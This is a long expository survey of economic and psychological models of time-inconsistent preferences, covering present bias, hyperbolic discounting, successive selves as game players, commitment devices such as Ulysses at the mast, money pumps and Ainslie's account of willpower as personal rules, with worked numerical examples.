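# Agents with changing preferences and internal subagents: game-theoretic models, commitment devices and their alternatives

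## What it means for one agent to have several preferences

Some theories of choice describe a single decision-maker as a group of agents whose preferences differ. A subagent is a part of the decision-maker that these theories treat as having its own preferences. Economists began to build such models in the 1950s to explain why people abandon a plan without having learned anything new. Psychologists and philosophers have used similar models for temptation and weakness of will, and more recently some writers on artificial intelligence have applied them to artificial agents. Competing theories explain the abandoned plans with one agent and one set of preferences.

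Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, gives the example of a person for whom exercise lowers utility by 6 units on the day she does it and raises it by 8 units the next day. She gives full weight to utility on the current day and half weight to all later utility. Today, exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (8 − 6) = +1 to her, because both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she plans to do it. Tomorrow the loss is immediate and counts in full, while the gain still counts for half, so exercising is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, and she cancels. Exercising on the following day will then look worth +1 again, so she can keep planning and cancelling indefinitely.

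### Preferences, utility and discounting

A preference ranks one option above another, meaning that the person would take the first over the second. A utility function represents her ranking with numbers, giving a higher number to an option she prefers. This is not always possible. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) lists the usual conditions: completeness (she can compare any two options), transitivity (her rankings do not run in a circle) and continuity (her rankings do not jump when an option changes very slightly).

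When the options stretch over several dates, a discount function gives the weight of the pleasure and pain on each date. These need not arrive on the same day as money. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) gives the example of a pay cheque that a worker fully expects. If she has enough cash for the weekend and the interest rate is zero, receiving the cheque on Monday instead of Friday does not change what she will enjoy or suffer, however impatient she is.

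The standard discount function is exponential. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. With a factor δ for each period of delay, it gives

Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …

where uₜ is the utility that the person feels in period t and Uₜ is the value of the whole stream as she sees it from t. Earlier economists had a more crowded picture. As Frederick and colleagues tell the history, John Rae and his successors in the nineteenth century treated saving and spending as the joint product of conflicting motives, such as self-restraint, care for one's heirs and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand. Samuelson's formula compressed all of them into one number. He did not claim that people really maximise such a sum, and called the assumption "completely arbitrary", but economists adopted it almost at once.

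A person who discounts exponentially never plans to exercise and then cancels. The plan is worth δ(8δ − 6) when evaluated today and 8δ − 6 when evaluated tomorrow, and these values always have the same sign. A person whose δ is above ¾ plans to exercise and does so, and anyone whose δ is below ¾ never makes the plan. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential functions are the only ones that rule out such reversals, among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay.

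A single discount rate also fits badly with how people treat the near and the far future. Laibson calculates that someone who discounts utility by 1 per cent per day would value 100 units a year away at about 2.6 units today, and 100 units ten years away at practically nothing. Yet people who are impatient about this week still save and get an education, as Schilbach observes in the MIT lecture *Time Preferences (Theory) II*.

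Hyperbolic discounting allows for both. It gives a payoff k periods away the weight 1/(1 + αk), so that one more day of waiting matters less and less as the delay grows. Curves of this kind have performed well in experiments with humans and with other animals, as Shefrin (2025) reports in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*. Present bias, also known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is a simpler approximation. It keeps δ and adds one factor β, below 1, that multiplies everything after the current period:

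Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The exercise example has β = ½ and δ = 1, so all the discounting falls between today and tomorrow. The table shows how three people with different discount functions value the same exercise session as its day approaches.

| Days until the exercise | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, α = 1 | Present-biased, β = ½, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.87 | +0.10 | +1 |
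| 2 | +0.97 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | +1.08 | −0.33 | +1 |
| 0 | +1.20 | −2 | −2 |

The exponential discounter cares more about the session as it comes closer but never changes her mind. The hyperbolic discounter favours it only while it is more than two days off. The present-biased person favours it until the day arrives. More generally, a present-biased person makes this plan and then breaks it whenever 8δ > 6 but 8βδ < 6. If δ = 1, this happens for any β below ¾.

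She may also carry out only part of a plan. In another lecture, Laibson (2018) lets the person choose an amount of effort e, which has an immediate cost of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. In advance, she maximises β(e − e²/2) and plans e = 1. On the day, she maximises βe − e²/2 and chooses e = β. If β is ½, she does half of what she planned.

### A changed preference or a changed situation

Time inconsistency means ranking the same dated options differently at different dates, with no new information. For example, on Monday a person might prefer exercising on Tuesday to resting, but on Tuesday prefer to rest. If she stays at home because she twisted her ankle on Tuesday morning, her preferences may have been consistent all along. Ericson and Laibson therefore define consistency over what a person wants in each possible state of affairs. On Monday she already prefers to rest if her ankle is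 twisted, and she still does on Tuesday when it is. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, makes the same point about complete plans such as "exercise unless injured". News can change what a consistent planner does, but not how she ranks these plans.

An outside observer who sees only the cancelled session can't tell whether present bias caused it. Suppose the exercise turns out to take an effort of 9 instead of 6. Then someone with no present bias cancels too, because 8 − 9 = −1. She misjudged the effort and has no conflict with herself. Schilbach's *Time Preferences (Applications) I*, another of the MIT lectures, raises the same doubt about a course in which students who set their own deadlines for papers got lower grades than students with evenly spaced deadlines. People regularly underestimate how long a task will take, and the lower grades alone can't separate that error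 from present bias. Schilbach puts more trust in a person's wish to restrict her own later options, since a mistake about effort gives her no particular reason to want that. Ericson and Laibson add that choices can reverse even when preferences are consistent, for instance if a person feels temptation only when she is choosing for the present. A reversal by itself is therefore fairly weak evidence of several preferences.

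An agent whose preferences will change is naive if she expects them to stay the same, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts how they will change. *Behavioral Economics* (Bushong, 2025) describes how each one plans. The naive agent works out the best plan for her whole future, carries out today's part, and recalculates tomorrow. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the last date, so she only makes plans that she will carry out.

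Economists write β̂ for the β that a person expects to have later. A fully naive person has β̂ = 1 and a fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, but people can fall in between. Schilbach gives the example of someone whose true β is 0.6 but who believes it will be 0.8. In the exercise example, she forecasts −6 + 0.8 × 8 = +0.4 and expects to go, but when the day comes she faces −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2 and stays at home. She expected her β to be below 1, but she still mispredicted her choice because her estimate was above ¾, the value β must exceed for her to go. Laibson predicts that neither the naive nor the sophisticated person will ever exercise, and that only the naive one will join a gym.

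### Selves in succession and parts at the same moment

One way to divide an agent is into successive selves, which are the same agent at different dates, treated as different players. Laibson begins his lecture with a Jerry Seinfeld routine in which Night Guy stays up late because getting up after five hours' sleep is Morning Guy's problem, and Morning Guy can do nothing about it. Most of what happens between such selves depends on the order in which they act. The earlier self chooses the situation the later one faces, and the later self decides what to do in it but can't punish the earlier self, who is already gone.

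Simultaneous subagents, by contrast, are parts with different preferences that are active at the same time. Ericson and Laibson trace the idea back to Plato's image of the soul as a charioteer with one noble horse and one unruly one. Since neither part moves first, a theorist has to add a rule for how the conflict ends. The rule might let one part overrule another at some loss to the agent, or it might require all the parts to agree. Shefrin argues that the evidence on human choice favours a model of this kind, in which a deliberate system conflicts with an automatic one, over a game between selves at different dates. He has a stake in the question, since he and Richard Thaler published the first formal economic model of simultaneous subagents in 1981.

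Choices alone may not tell the two apart. The formula for present bias can be rearranged, without changing any of its values, into

Uₜ = β(uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …) + (1 − β)uₜ

which is the weighted sum of a patient part, with weight β, and a part that cares only about the current period, with weight 1 − β. On Monday the short-sighted part has nothing at stake in Tuesday's exercise, and the patient part gets its way: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = +1. On Tuesday the short-sighted part stands to lose 6, and the sum is ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = −2. These are the numbers of the original example. A Monday self who loses to a Tuesday self, and two parts who are both present on both days, can lead to exactly the same cancelled session.

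### Ulysses and the mast

Strotz began his paper with a passage from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Collins, in *Commitment*, treats him as a sophisticated agent with present bias. Using the numbers from the exercise example, suppose joining the Sirens is worth 6 to Ulysses when he hears them, and survival is worth 8 afterwards. In port, with β = ½, he values the Sirens at 3 and survival at 4, so he wants to sail past. Within earshot, he values the Sirens at 6 and survival still at 4, so he will jump overboard to join them.

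Ulysses could also take a longer route that avoids the Sirens and brings him home late, which is worth 7 on arrival and therefore 3.5 in port. Ulysses in port and Ulysses within earshot are two players in a game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player makes his best available choice in every situation that could arise, including those nobody expects to reach. This rules out empty threats and promises. Resolving in port to ignore the song is an empty promise, because the Ulysses within earshot would have to keep it, and he prefers to jump.

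We can find the equilibrium by working backwards. If Ulysses is within earshot of the Sirens and free to move, he jumps. In port, the short route is therefore worth only 3 to him, so he takes the long one, which is worth 3.5. This is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that one's later selves will carry out. A naive Ulysses doesn't foresee that he will jump, so he believes the short route is worth 4, takes it, and dies.

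If the crew tie Ulysses up, the later Ulysses has no choice to make, and the earlier one gets the outcome he values at 4, which is better for him than taking the long way round. The rope is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or raises its price. Schilbach treats removal as the limiting case, in which the price is infinite. Ericson and Laibson reserve the term for arrangements that people make to constrain themselves. Their definition excludes a general who burns the bridge behind her own army, because her aim is to show the enemy that she cannot retreat.

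Commitment devices matter as evidence because a person who discounts exponentially and faces no opponent has no use for them. She can ignore an option she does not want, and she may be glad to have it if circumstances change. If people pay for commitment devices, a model with conflicting selves can explain why, but Ericson and Laibson also describe theories in which consistent preferences give rise to a taste for commitment.

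### The money pump

The usual argument that inconsistency is irrational, and not just unfortunate, is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences poorer. In the textbook case, the agent has circular preferences. She prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana. She starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She now has an apple again but is three pennies poorer. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign the apple a higher number than itself.

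Time inconsistency allows a similar trick. Today a trader offers the person in the exercise example a binding booking to exercise tomorrow, for a fee of half a unit of utility. She accepts because the plan is worth +1 to her today. Tomorrow exercising is worth −2 to her, so she accepts when the trader offers to release her for a fee of 1 unit. She ends up not exercising, as she would have without the trader, but she has paid 1.5 units in fees.

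This looks like a failure of reason because nobody deceived her and she learned nothing along the way. She agreed to each trade, yet on both days she would rank the result below having refused them all. An agent that maximises one unchanging utility function is safe from this, since every trade it accepts must leave it better off by the same standard.

The argument fails against a sophisticated person, who foresees that she will buy the release. To her the booking is worth −½ now and −½ × 1 for tomorrow's fee, a total of −1, so she turns it down. The pump works on naive agents, and the fault it exposes may be bad forecasting more than changing preferences. A deeper difficulty is that the charge of irrationality holds only if both losses fall on one agent who ought to care about both. If one woman had bought the booking on Monday and another had paid to be rid of it on Tuesday, nobody would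 call either of them irrational. Someone who takes successive selves literally will say that the same is true of one person on two days.

### Two readings of "subagent"

How literally to take the selves depends on what a theorist is claiming. On a structural reading, subagents are parts inside the agent that have separate preferences and that one could in principle find. In this spirit, Laibson lists brain research that links self-control to a region of the prefrontal cortex, along with economic models that give a person two interacting brain systems. Shefrin's case for two systems also rests partly on the view that a model should capture how people decide as well as what they choose.

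On a descriptive reading, a subagent is a way of organising an agent's choices. Calling Monday's self a player means only that the person chooses as if Monday's self and Tuesday's self were playing a game. The history of the present-bias formula fits this view. As Ericson and Laibson point out, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 for a sequence of generations, with uₜ as the utility of one generation and uₜ₊₁ as that of the next. Later economists applied the same equation to one person on different days. It works equally well in both cases, although different generations are separate people and one person's selves on different days may not be.

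The descriptive reading is easier to defend because it is a weaker claim, but it gives little reason to prefer one division over another when both fit the same behaviour, as the two accounts of the cancelled session do. The structural reading is easier to refute. If a patient system and a short-sighted one exist, a drug or an injury that affects only the short-sighted one should make the person more likely to go to the gym as planned. If it had no such effect, that would be evidence against the structural reading, even if the formula fitted every choice she had ever made.

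## 1955 to 1973: successive selves as players in a game

The idea of a person as a series of players grew out of a question about saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up by a fixed date. The stock earns no interest, and she knows in advance what she will own and what she will enjoy. She chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz asked whether she will still follow it later if she is free to reconsider. His model has no risk, so new information cannot explain a change of plan.

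### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent

Strotz separated two reasons why a future pleasure can carry more or less weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter to him because that is his birthday, or because the day is near. The first reason has the same force all year, while the second grows stronger as the day approaches. He therefore made the utility function u depend on the calendar date and the discount function λ depend on the distance in time. Seen from date τ, utility at date t has the weight λ(t − τ). As τ advances, u stays fixed and only λ shifts.

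Suppose it is 1956 and the consumer is dividing goods between 1957 and 1958. Her decision depends on the ratio of the weights λ(2)/λ(1), because 1958 is two years away and 1957 is one year away. In 1957 she can divide the same goods again, but her decision then depends on λ(1)/λ(0). She will confirm her earlier decision only if the two ratios are equal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it. If λ(0) = 1 and λ(1) = k, then λ(2) = k² and λ(3) = k³, which is exponential discounting. Present bias with β = ½ and δ = 1 does not meet this condition, since λ(1)/λ(0) is ½ and λ(2)/λ(1) is 1.

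Strotz's own proof treats time as continuous. Let m(t) be marginal utility, the utility of a little more consumption at date t. In the best plan, λ(t)m(t) is the same at every date, because otherwise she could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. Marginal utility must therefore rise at exactly the rate at which λ falls. This gives one condition for the best plan as seen from date 0 and another for the best plan as seen from τ:

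λ′(t)/λ(t) = −m′(t)/m(t)

λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −m′(t)/m(t)

If she sticks to her plan, the right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal for all t and τ. The discount function then falls by a constant proportion per unit of time, so λ(t) = kᵗ, which Strotz called the harmony case.

The theorem assumes that λ depends only on distance in time. Tyson (2006), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the general condition. Plans stay consistent if and only if the self at date t always gives date s the weight σ(s)/σ(t), for some function σ of the calendar date. A person's selves then all agree on how much 1958 matters relative to 1957, even if the pattern of weights is strange, such as one that counts every leap year double.

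### Precommitment and consistent planning

Strotz described two things that a person outside the harmony case can do if she learns to distrust her later choices. One is precommitment, his term for using a commitment device. His examples include Christmas clubs, a form of saving that was hard to justify because its return was low, and the managers whom actors hired to look after their money. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He also mentioned joining the army, and marriage "for the sake of 'settling down'". He added that anyone who precommits should expect to regret it for a while, since otherwise there would have been no point in doing it.

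Precommitment need not be prudent. A borrower who can't default binds her later selves to pay for a pleasure she enjoys now. Strotz contrasted this with a contract to save a certain amount each month, which divides goods among future dates before any of those dates arrives.

Most of these examples have other explanations. An even salary, for instance, makes budgeting easier even for someone with no internal conflict. Strotz found it more puzzling that people do not commit themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people value keeping their options open. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that weak demand for commitment is little evidence against his theory.

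The other strategy is consistent planning, which Ulysses follows when he takes the long route. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to act as if it were exponential. On this view, people splurge and binge when they revert to the original function. Strotz explained the spending habits of poor Americans as a failure of this training. The sociologists he cited for the facts attributed those habits to the anxiety that comes with a low and irregular income, and his model provides no way to decide between the two explanations.

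### A cake in three periods

The two strategies are easiest to compare in a small example. A person has a cake of size 1 to eat over three periods. A slice of size c gives her utility ln c, so each extra crumb adds less than the one before. She has β = ½ and δ = 1. Her first self wants to maximise

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

With logarithmic utility, her best plan divides the cake in proportion to the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives slices of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

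She eats the first half. Her second self has the other half and maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. The weights are 1 and ½, so this self eats two-thirds of it and leaves one-third.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first self's plan | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What she eats without commitment | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

That is how things go for a naive person, who believes in the plan until the second period. A sophisticated person knows from the start that if she leaves an amount R, her second self will eat 2R/3 and her third self R/3. Her first self therefore maximises

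ln c₁ + ½ ln(2R/3) + ½ ln(R/3) = ln c₁ + ln R + ½ ln(2/9), where R = 1 − c₁

The last term is a constant, and the rest is greatest when c₁ = ½, so she eats the same three slices as the naive person.

The naive and sophisticated first selves still differ in how much cake they would give up for commitment. If the first self could force her successors to share equally, the constant would rise from ½ ln(2/9) to ½ ln(1/4), a gain of about 0.059. The weights on the three logarithms add up to 2, so losing a fraction x of the cake lowers her utility by −2 ln(1 − x). This loss equals the gain at x = 1 − (8/9)^¼, so a sophisticated first self would give up about 2.9 per cent of the cake. A naive one would give up nothing, because she expects equal shares anyway.

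Held to two slices of 1/4, the second self would give up about 5.5 per cent of the remaining half to undo the commitment. Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they want, a standard they call consumer sovereignty. Here it isn't clear whose wants should count. Strotz concluded that the standard has no meaning in such a case, because the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared the individual to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with his own favourites.

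As a practical rule, he suggested trusting a person's decisions about periods that are all still some way off, such as how to divide her spending over the rest of her life, starting a couple of years from now. In the cake example, a self who lived one period earlier and ate nothing would apply the same β to all three slices and make each 1/3 of the cake. This rule may be sensible, but it lets one self decide for the others, and nothing in the theory implies that they should accept her decision.

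### Pollak's result and why it needs logarithms

Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people consume the same amounts if their utility is logarithmic, whatever their discount function. This is because the logarithm of a share of the remainder R is the logarithm of the share plus the logarithm of R, so how the second self divides R doesn't affect how much the first self wants to leave.

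Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend the result to the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), which becomes logarithmic as θ approaches 1. A higher θ means that the person is less willing to shift consumption between dates. If her preferences are inconsistent, the sophisticated person saves more than the naive one when θ is above 1 and less when it is below 1. For the same cake, with β = ½ and δ = 1, the first slice is:

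| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

Two opposite effects of foresight partly explain this. If the first self expects her successor to misuse what she leaves, she has a reason to eat more now, but also a reason to leave more, because little will otherwise remain for the last period. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. Groneck and colleagues call this account incomplete because it covers only the sophisticated person, while the naive one also changes her saving when the discount weights change. Their proof depends on whether the function x^θ curves upwards or downwards, and at θ = 1 it is a straight line. The shape of the discount function affects the size of the difference but never its direction.

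A campaign that taught people about their own inconsistency would therefore raise saving only if θ were above 1. This result can fail with risky wages or a ban on borrowing, because the share that a later self consumes then depends on how much she inherits. The first self can influence that share through her own saving, and even logarithmic utility no longer guarantees that naive and sophisticated people save the same amount.

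Pollak also corrected Strotz's claim that a consistent planner replaces her true discount function with the exponential one that has the same slope at the present moment. If she has a cake that must last ten years, logarithmic utility and a hyperbolic weight of 1/(1 + k) on a pleasure k years away, Strotz's formula implies that she starts eating at a rate that would finish the cake in about one year. Pollak's result implies that she eats as a naive person would, starting at a rate that would finish it in about 2.4 years.

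The mistake is visible in Strotz's derivation. He gave each self a short interval and fixed the total it could consume in that interval. The self could decide how to spread this amount over the interval, but not how much to leave to later selves, which is the most important choice. In a footnote, Strotz mentioned a version in which each self decides how much to consume in its own period, but he thought it "more complex and less fruitful". Pollak and the economists who followed him built on that version. According to the economist Jose Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

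### What the slices reveal

A person with a single, unchanging utility function, and so without any internal conflict, could also have chosen slices of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose she always gives the three periods the weights 3, 2 and 1. She plans these slices, and when the second period comes she divides the remaining half in the ratio 2 to 1, as she intended. Her weights are attached to calendar dates and satisfy Tyson's condition, so she is consistent even though her discounting is not exponential. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls this kind of plan "effectively consistent" and credits the general result for logarithmic utility to John Donaldson and Larry Selden.

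Donaldson and Selden (1981) prove in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* that an agent's demand can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis of changing tastes unless the economist first restricts the preferences the agent might have. In the cake example, the extra evidence would have to come from the agent's plans or her response to an offer of commitment. The person with weights 3, 2 and 1 predicts her slices correctly and would give up no cake to bind herself. The naive person predicts her slices wrongly, and the sophisticated person would give up as much as 2.9 per cent of the cake to bind herself.

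### A game between generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the β–δ formula to a nation in which each generation controls only its own saving. Their generations do not overlap, and Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) trace the present bias in this setting to parents' imperfect altruism towards their children. Phelps and Pollak called altruism perfect, which corresponds to β = 1, when a generation weighs its own consumption against its children's exactly as it weighs any later generation's against the next (quoted in *Perfect and total altruism*, 2008). If β is lower, each generation wants its descendants to be more generous to their children than it is to its own.

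Suppose that wealth grows at a fixed rate, utility is logarithmic, there are infinitely many generations, β = ½ and δ = 0.9. The present generation would like to pass on 82 per cent of its wealth and bind all its successors to pass on 90 per cent, but it cannot bind them. In the equilibrium where each generation takes the others' saving as given, all pass on 82 per cent. Yet each would prefer a common rule under which all generations, including itself, passed on 89 per cent. If β were 1, all these figures would be 90 per cent and there would be no conflict.

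The economist Kenneth Arrow later revived this view of saving in a lecture on how society should discount the future. The generations he describes know they have a duty to treat all generations equally, but do not feel obliged to sacrifice themselves completely to it, so they too end up in a game. In the 1990s, Laibson turned the β–δ formula into a standard model of one person's choices.

### Peleg and Yaari's search for equilibrium

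Pollak's method starts with the last self and works backwards, which requires every self to have a best choice. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari pointed out in 1973 that a self may have no best choice when it can choose from a continuous range of amounts.

In an artificial example, four selves share a cake. If the third self inherits more than half the cake, it eats everything. If it inherits less than half, it splits what it has equally with the fourth, and at exactly half it is indifferent between the two. The second self wants to leave the third just enough cake that it eats everything. The first self wants the third to share, and would like to leave as much cake as it can without the third eating everything.

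If the third self eats everything when it inherits exactly half, the first self wants to leave just under half. There is no largest amount below half, so the first self has no best choice. If the third self instead shares when it inherits exactly half, a second self that has inherited more than half wants to leave just over half. There is no smallest amount above half, so the second self has no best choice.

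The difficulty also arises with less contrived tastes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, consider agents who always face some pair of nearly identical consumption paths where they would commit to one but choose the other if left free. They show that if consumption can take any value in a range, the β–δ model can't accommodate such an agent over more than three periods.

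Peleg and Yaari treated the self in each period as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A strategy may depend on what happened earlier as well as on how much cake is left, which resolves the example. The third self can share if the first self left exactly half, and eat everything if the second self inherited more and cut it down to half. The first and second selves then each have a best choice.

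Plans that ignore history in this way are simpler, and economists call them Markov-consistent. They do not always exist, as Bernheim and Ray (1986) note in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, but they do exist over a finite horizon if production is uncertain. Uncertainty plausibly helps because it prevents any self from aiming at an exact threshold.

Letting strategies depend on history can also produce too many equilibria. A person might save this year only because she expects that one lapse would set off years of overspending. But after a lapse she could forgive it and return to the better plan, so it is doubtful whether that expectation should have kept her saving. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that subgame perfection is too weak for the problem that Strotz and Pollak posed, and proposes a stricter condition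 that also covers groups who can renegotiate their agreements.

All this work assumes sophisticated selves. Tyson complains that later economists relied on these papers to justify making sophistication the standard assumption, although the papers were written to repair Strotz's theory and did not address whether real consumers are sophisticated. The objection is fair, because whether a game between selves describes a particular person depends on whether she foresees her own choices, which an existence proof cannot show.

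### Many players, each with many selves

Mathematicians have since extended the game to several people at once, and to inconsistency with causes other than impatience. One such cause is mean-variance preferences, which are common in finance. An investor with these preferences values a gamble by its average result minus a penalty for its variance, a measure of how widely the results spread.

Suppose the penalty is 0.3 times the variance. A first coin toss leaves the investor with 0 or 4, and she may then accept a second toss that wins 3 or loses 1. Before the first toss, her best plan is to accept the second only if she loses the first. The average result is then 2.5 and the variance 4.25, for a value of 1.225, compared with 0.8 if she never accepts. But once she has lost, accepting is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so she refuses. When she made the plan, accepting after a loss added little to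 the total variance, because it raised her average result after a loss and so narrowed the gap between losing and winning. After the loss, that gap no longer matters to her. She abandons the plan even though she had foreseen the possible loss and does not discount the future.

Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, study games in which every player has preferences of this kind. In their equilibrium, no player gains by deviating given what the others do, and none of a player's later selves wants to deviate from that player's own strategy. Finding it with N players means solving 3N linked equations that run backwards from the final date and contain random terms. They therefore also analyse a mean-field game, where each player responds to the crowd as a whole and only three such equations are needed. If the mean-field game has a single equilibrium, the equilibria of the finite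 games approach it as N grows, and they calculate how fast. To their knowledge, nobody had proved this for players with inconsistent preferences.

Strotz's paper treated time as continuous, and the definition of equilibrium in that setting remains unsettled. Possamaï and Rossato describe the usual definition as weak. It requires only that no self gain, to a first approximation, by deviating for a very short time, so a strategy can qualify even if some self would do better by changing it. Yu-Jui Huang and Zhou Zhou proposed a stronger definition that rules out such strategies, but Xue Dong He and Zhaoli Jiang showed that an equilibrium in the stronger sense does not always exist.

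## From 1975: willpower as a rule, a resolution or a reputation

Strotz's sophisticated planner either uses a commitment device or settles for consistent planning. Many people seem to do neither. They decide to give up smoking or to write five pages a day, and some keep to it even though nothing outside them enforces the decision. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, proposed in 1975 that people can resist a temptation by treating it as one of a series. Economists later turned his idea into a game about a person's reputation with herself. Several philosophers have argued instead that a person can keep to a plan without bargaining between selves.

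### Adding up a series of choices

Ainslie's argument starts from hyperbolic discounting, which values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1 + kD). Suppose a person's impatience k is 1 per day and she can have 6 now or 10 tomorrow. The 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 to her today, so she takes the 6. Now suppose the same offer returns every five days, and she must settle five such choices at once. The table shows what each is worth to her today, with the gains calculated before rounding.

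| Date of the offer | Taking 6 at once | Waiting a day for 10 | Gain from waiting | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.00 | 5.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Day 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| Day 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | +0.29 | −0.28 |
| Day 15 | 0.38 | 0.59 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Day 20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | +0.17 | +0.10 |

Waiting every time is worth 8.30 and taking the 6 every time is worth 8.21, so she prefers to wait. With only four choices, she would have preferred to take the 6. One more day of delay halves the value of a reward available today, but takes less than 5 per cent off the value of one that is 20 days away. She is therefore patient about all the later offers, and what she gains by waiting for them outweighs what she loses by waiting for the first.

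An exponential discounter gets no such help from a series. For an offer D days away, her gain from waiting is δᴰ(10δ − 6), so for all five offers it is

(10δ − 6)(1 + δ⁵ + δ¹⁰ + δ¹⁵ + δ²⁰)

The second bracket is always positive, so if she prefers the 6 in a single choice, she prefers it in a series of any length. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, therefore treats the effect as a prediction that separates hyperbolic from exponential discounting. Present bias also produces the effect. With β = ½ and δ = 1, waiting loses 1 on today's offer and gains 2 on each later one, so a series of two is enough to make her prefer waiting.

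Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, tested the arithmetic on 252 adults, who made hypothetical choices between $500 now and $1,000 later. The researchers adjusted the delay until each participant was roughly indifferent, then repeated the procedure with both sums split into three or nine instalments, keeping the totals fixed. Earlier experiments had added rewards to make a series, which also raised the total, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. With the totals fixed, participants still accepted longer delays when the money came in a series, and the longest when it came in nine instalments. The formula, using each person's k from the single choice, predicted these delays with small errors that did not differ significantly from zero, though a stricter test could not establish that the errors were negligible.

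In this experiment, one choice fixed all the payments, so no later self could change it, whereas someone on a diet has to choose again at every meal.

### Why a lapse might set a precedent

By her standards today, the person in the table would do best to take the 6 now and have her later selves wait. That is worth 6 + 3.30 = 9.30, compared with 8.30 for waiting every time. A rule of always waiting therefore seems to have the same weakness as Ulysses' resolution to ignore the song, because each self has a reason to make an exception for itself.

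In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, Ainslie (2013) answers that a person uses her present choice to predict her later ones. If she takes the 6 today, she expects to take it next time too, and today's choice no longer looks like an exception. Ainslie compares her to a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but loses more if the cheating ends cooperation. She holds out only if she believes that her expectation of future restraint depends on holding out now.

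This belief has to be strong. In the five-choice example, a lapse gains her 1 today and puts later gains of 1.10 at risk. She will resist only if she thinks a lapse would lower her chance of waiting on each later occasion by at least 91 percentage points. If the offer comes ten times, the later gains add up to 1.63 and the threshold falls to 61 points. A rule that covers many occasions can therefore work even if she is less sure that one lapse will spoil the rest.

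Her choice also depends on which occasions she counts as similar. If she believes that today is special, she can indulge without expecting to do so again. A birthday is a fairly safe excuse because it comes once a year, whereas tiredness may come every evening. Ainslie describes people trying out such excuses and revising them until they find one they believe. Self-observation can also weaken restraint, as when a recovering alcoholic notices that she is putting off an unrelated task, takes this as a sign of weak will, expects to drink, and so loses part of her reason to abstain.

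Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, while the alcohol itself did not. This fits his view that a single drink can lead to a binge because of what the drinker concludes from it. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time similarly. After many broken promises, a vow of lifelong sobriety is not credible, but a promise to stay sober for one day may be credible enough to start with.

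The most direct test is a 2001 experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, which *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes in detail. For each participant, the experimenters found two sums of money that produced a reversal. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in ten. The experimenters then told participants that they would face the same choice five times, ten days apart, and could decide afresh each time. On hearing this, 33 per cent switched to the larger sum. Among those also told that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones, 46 per cent switched, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from 33 per cent. When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84 per cent switched.

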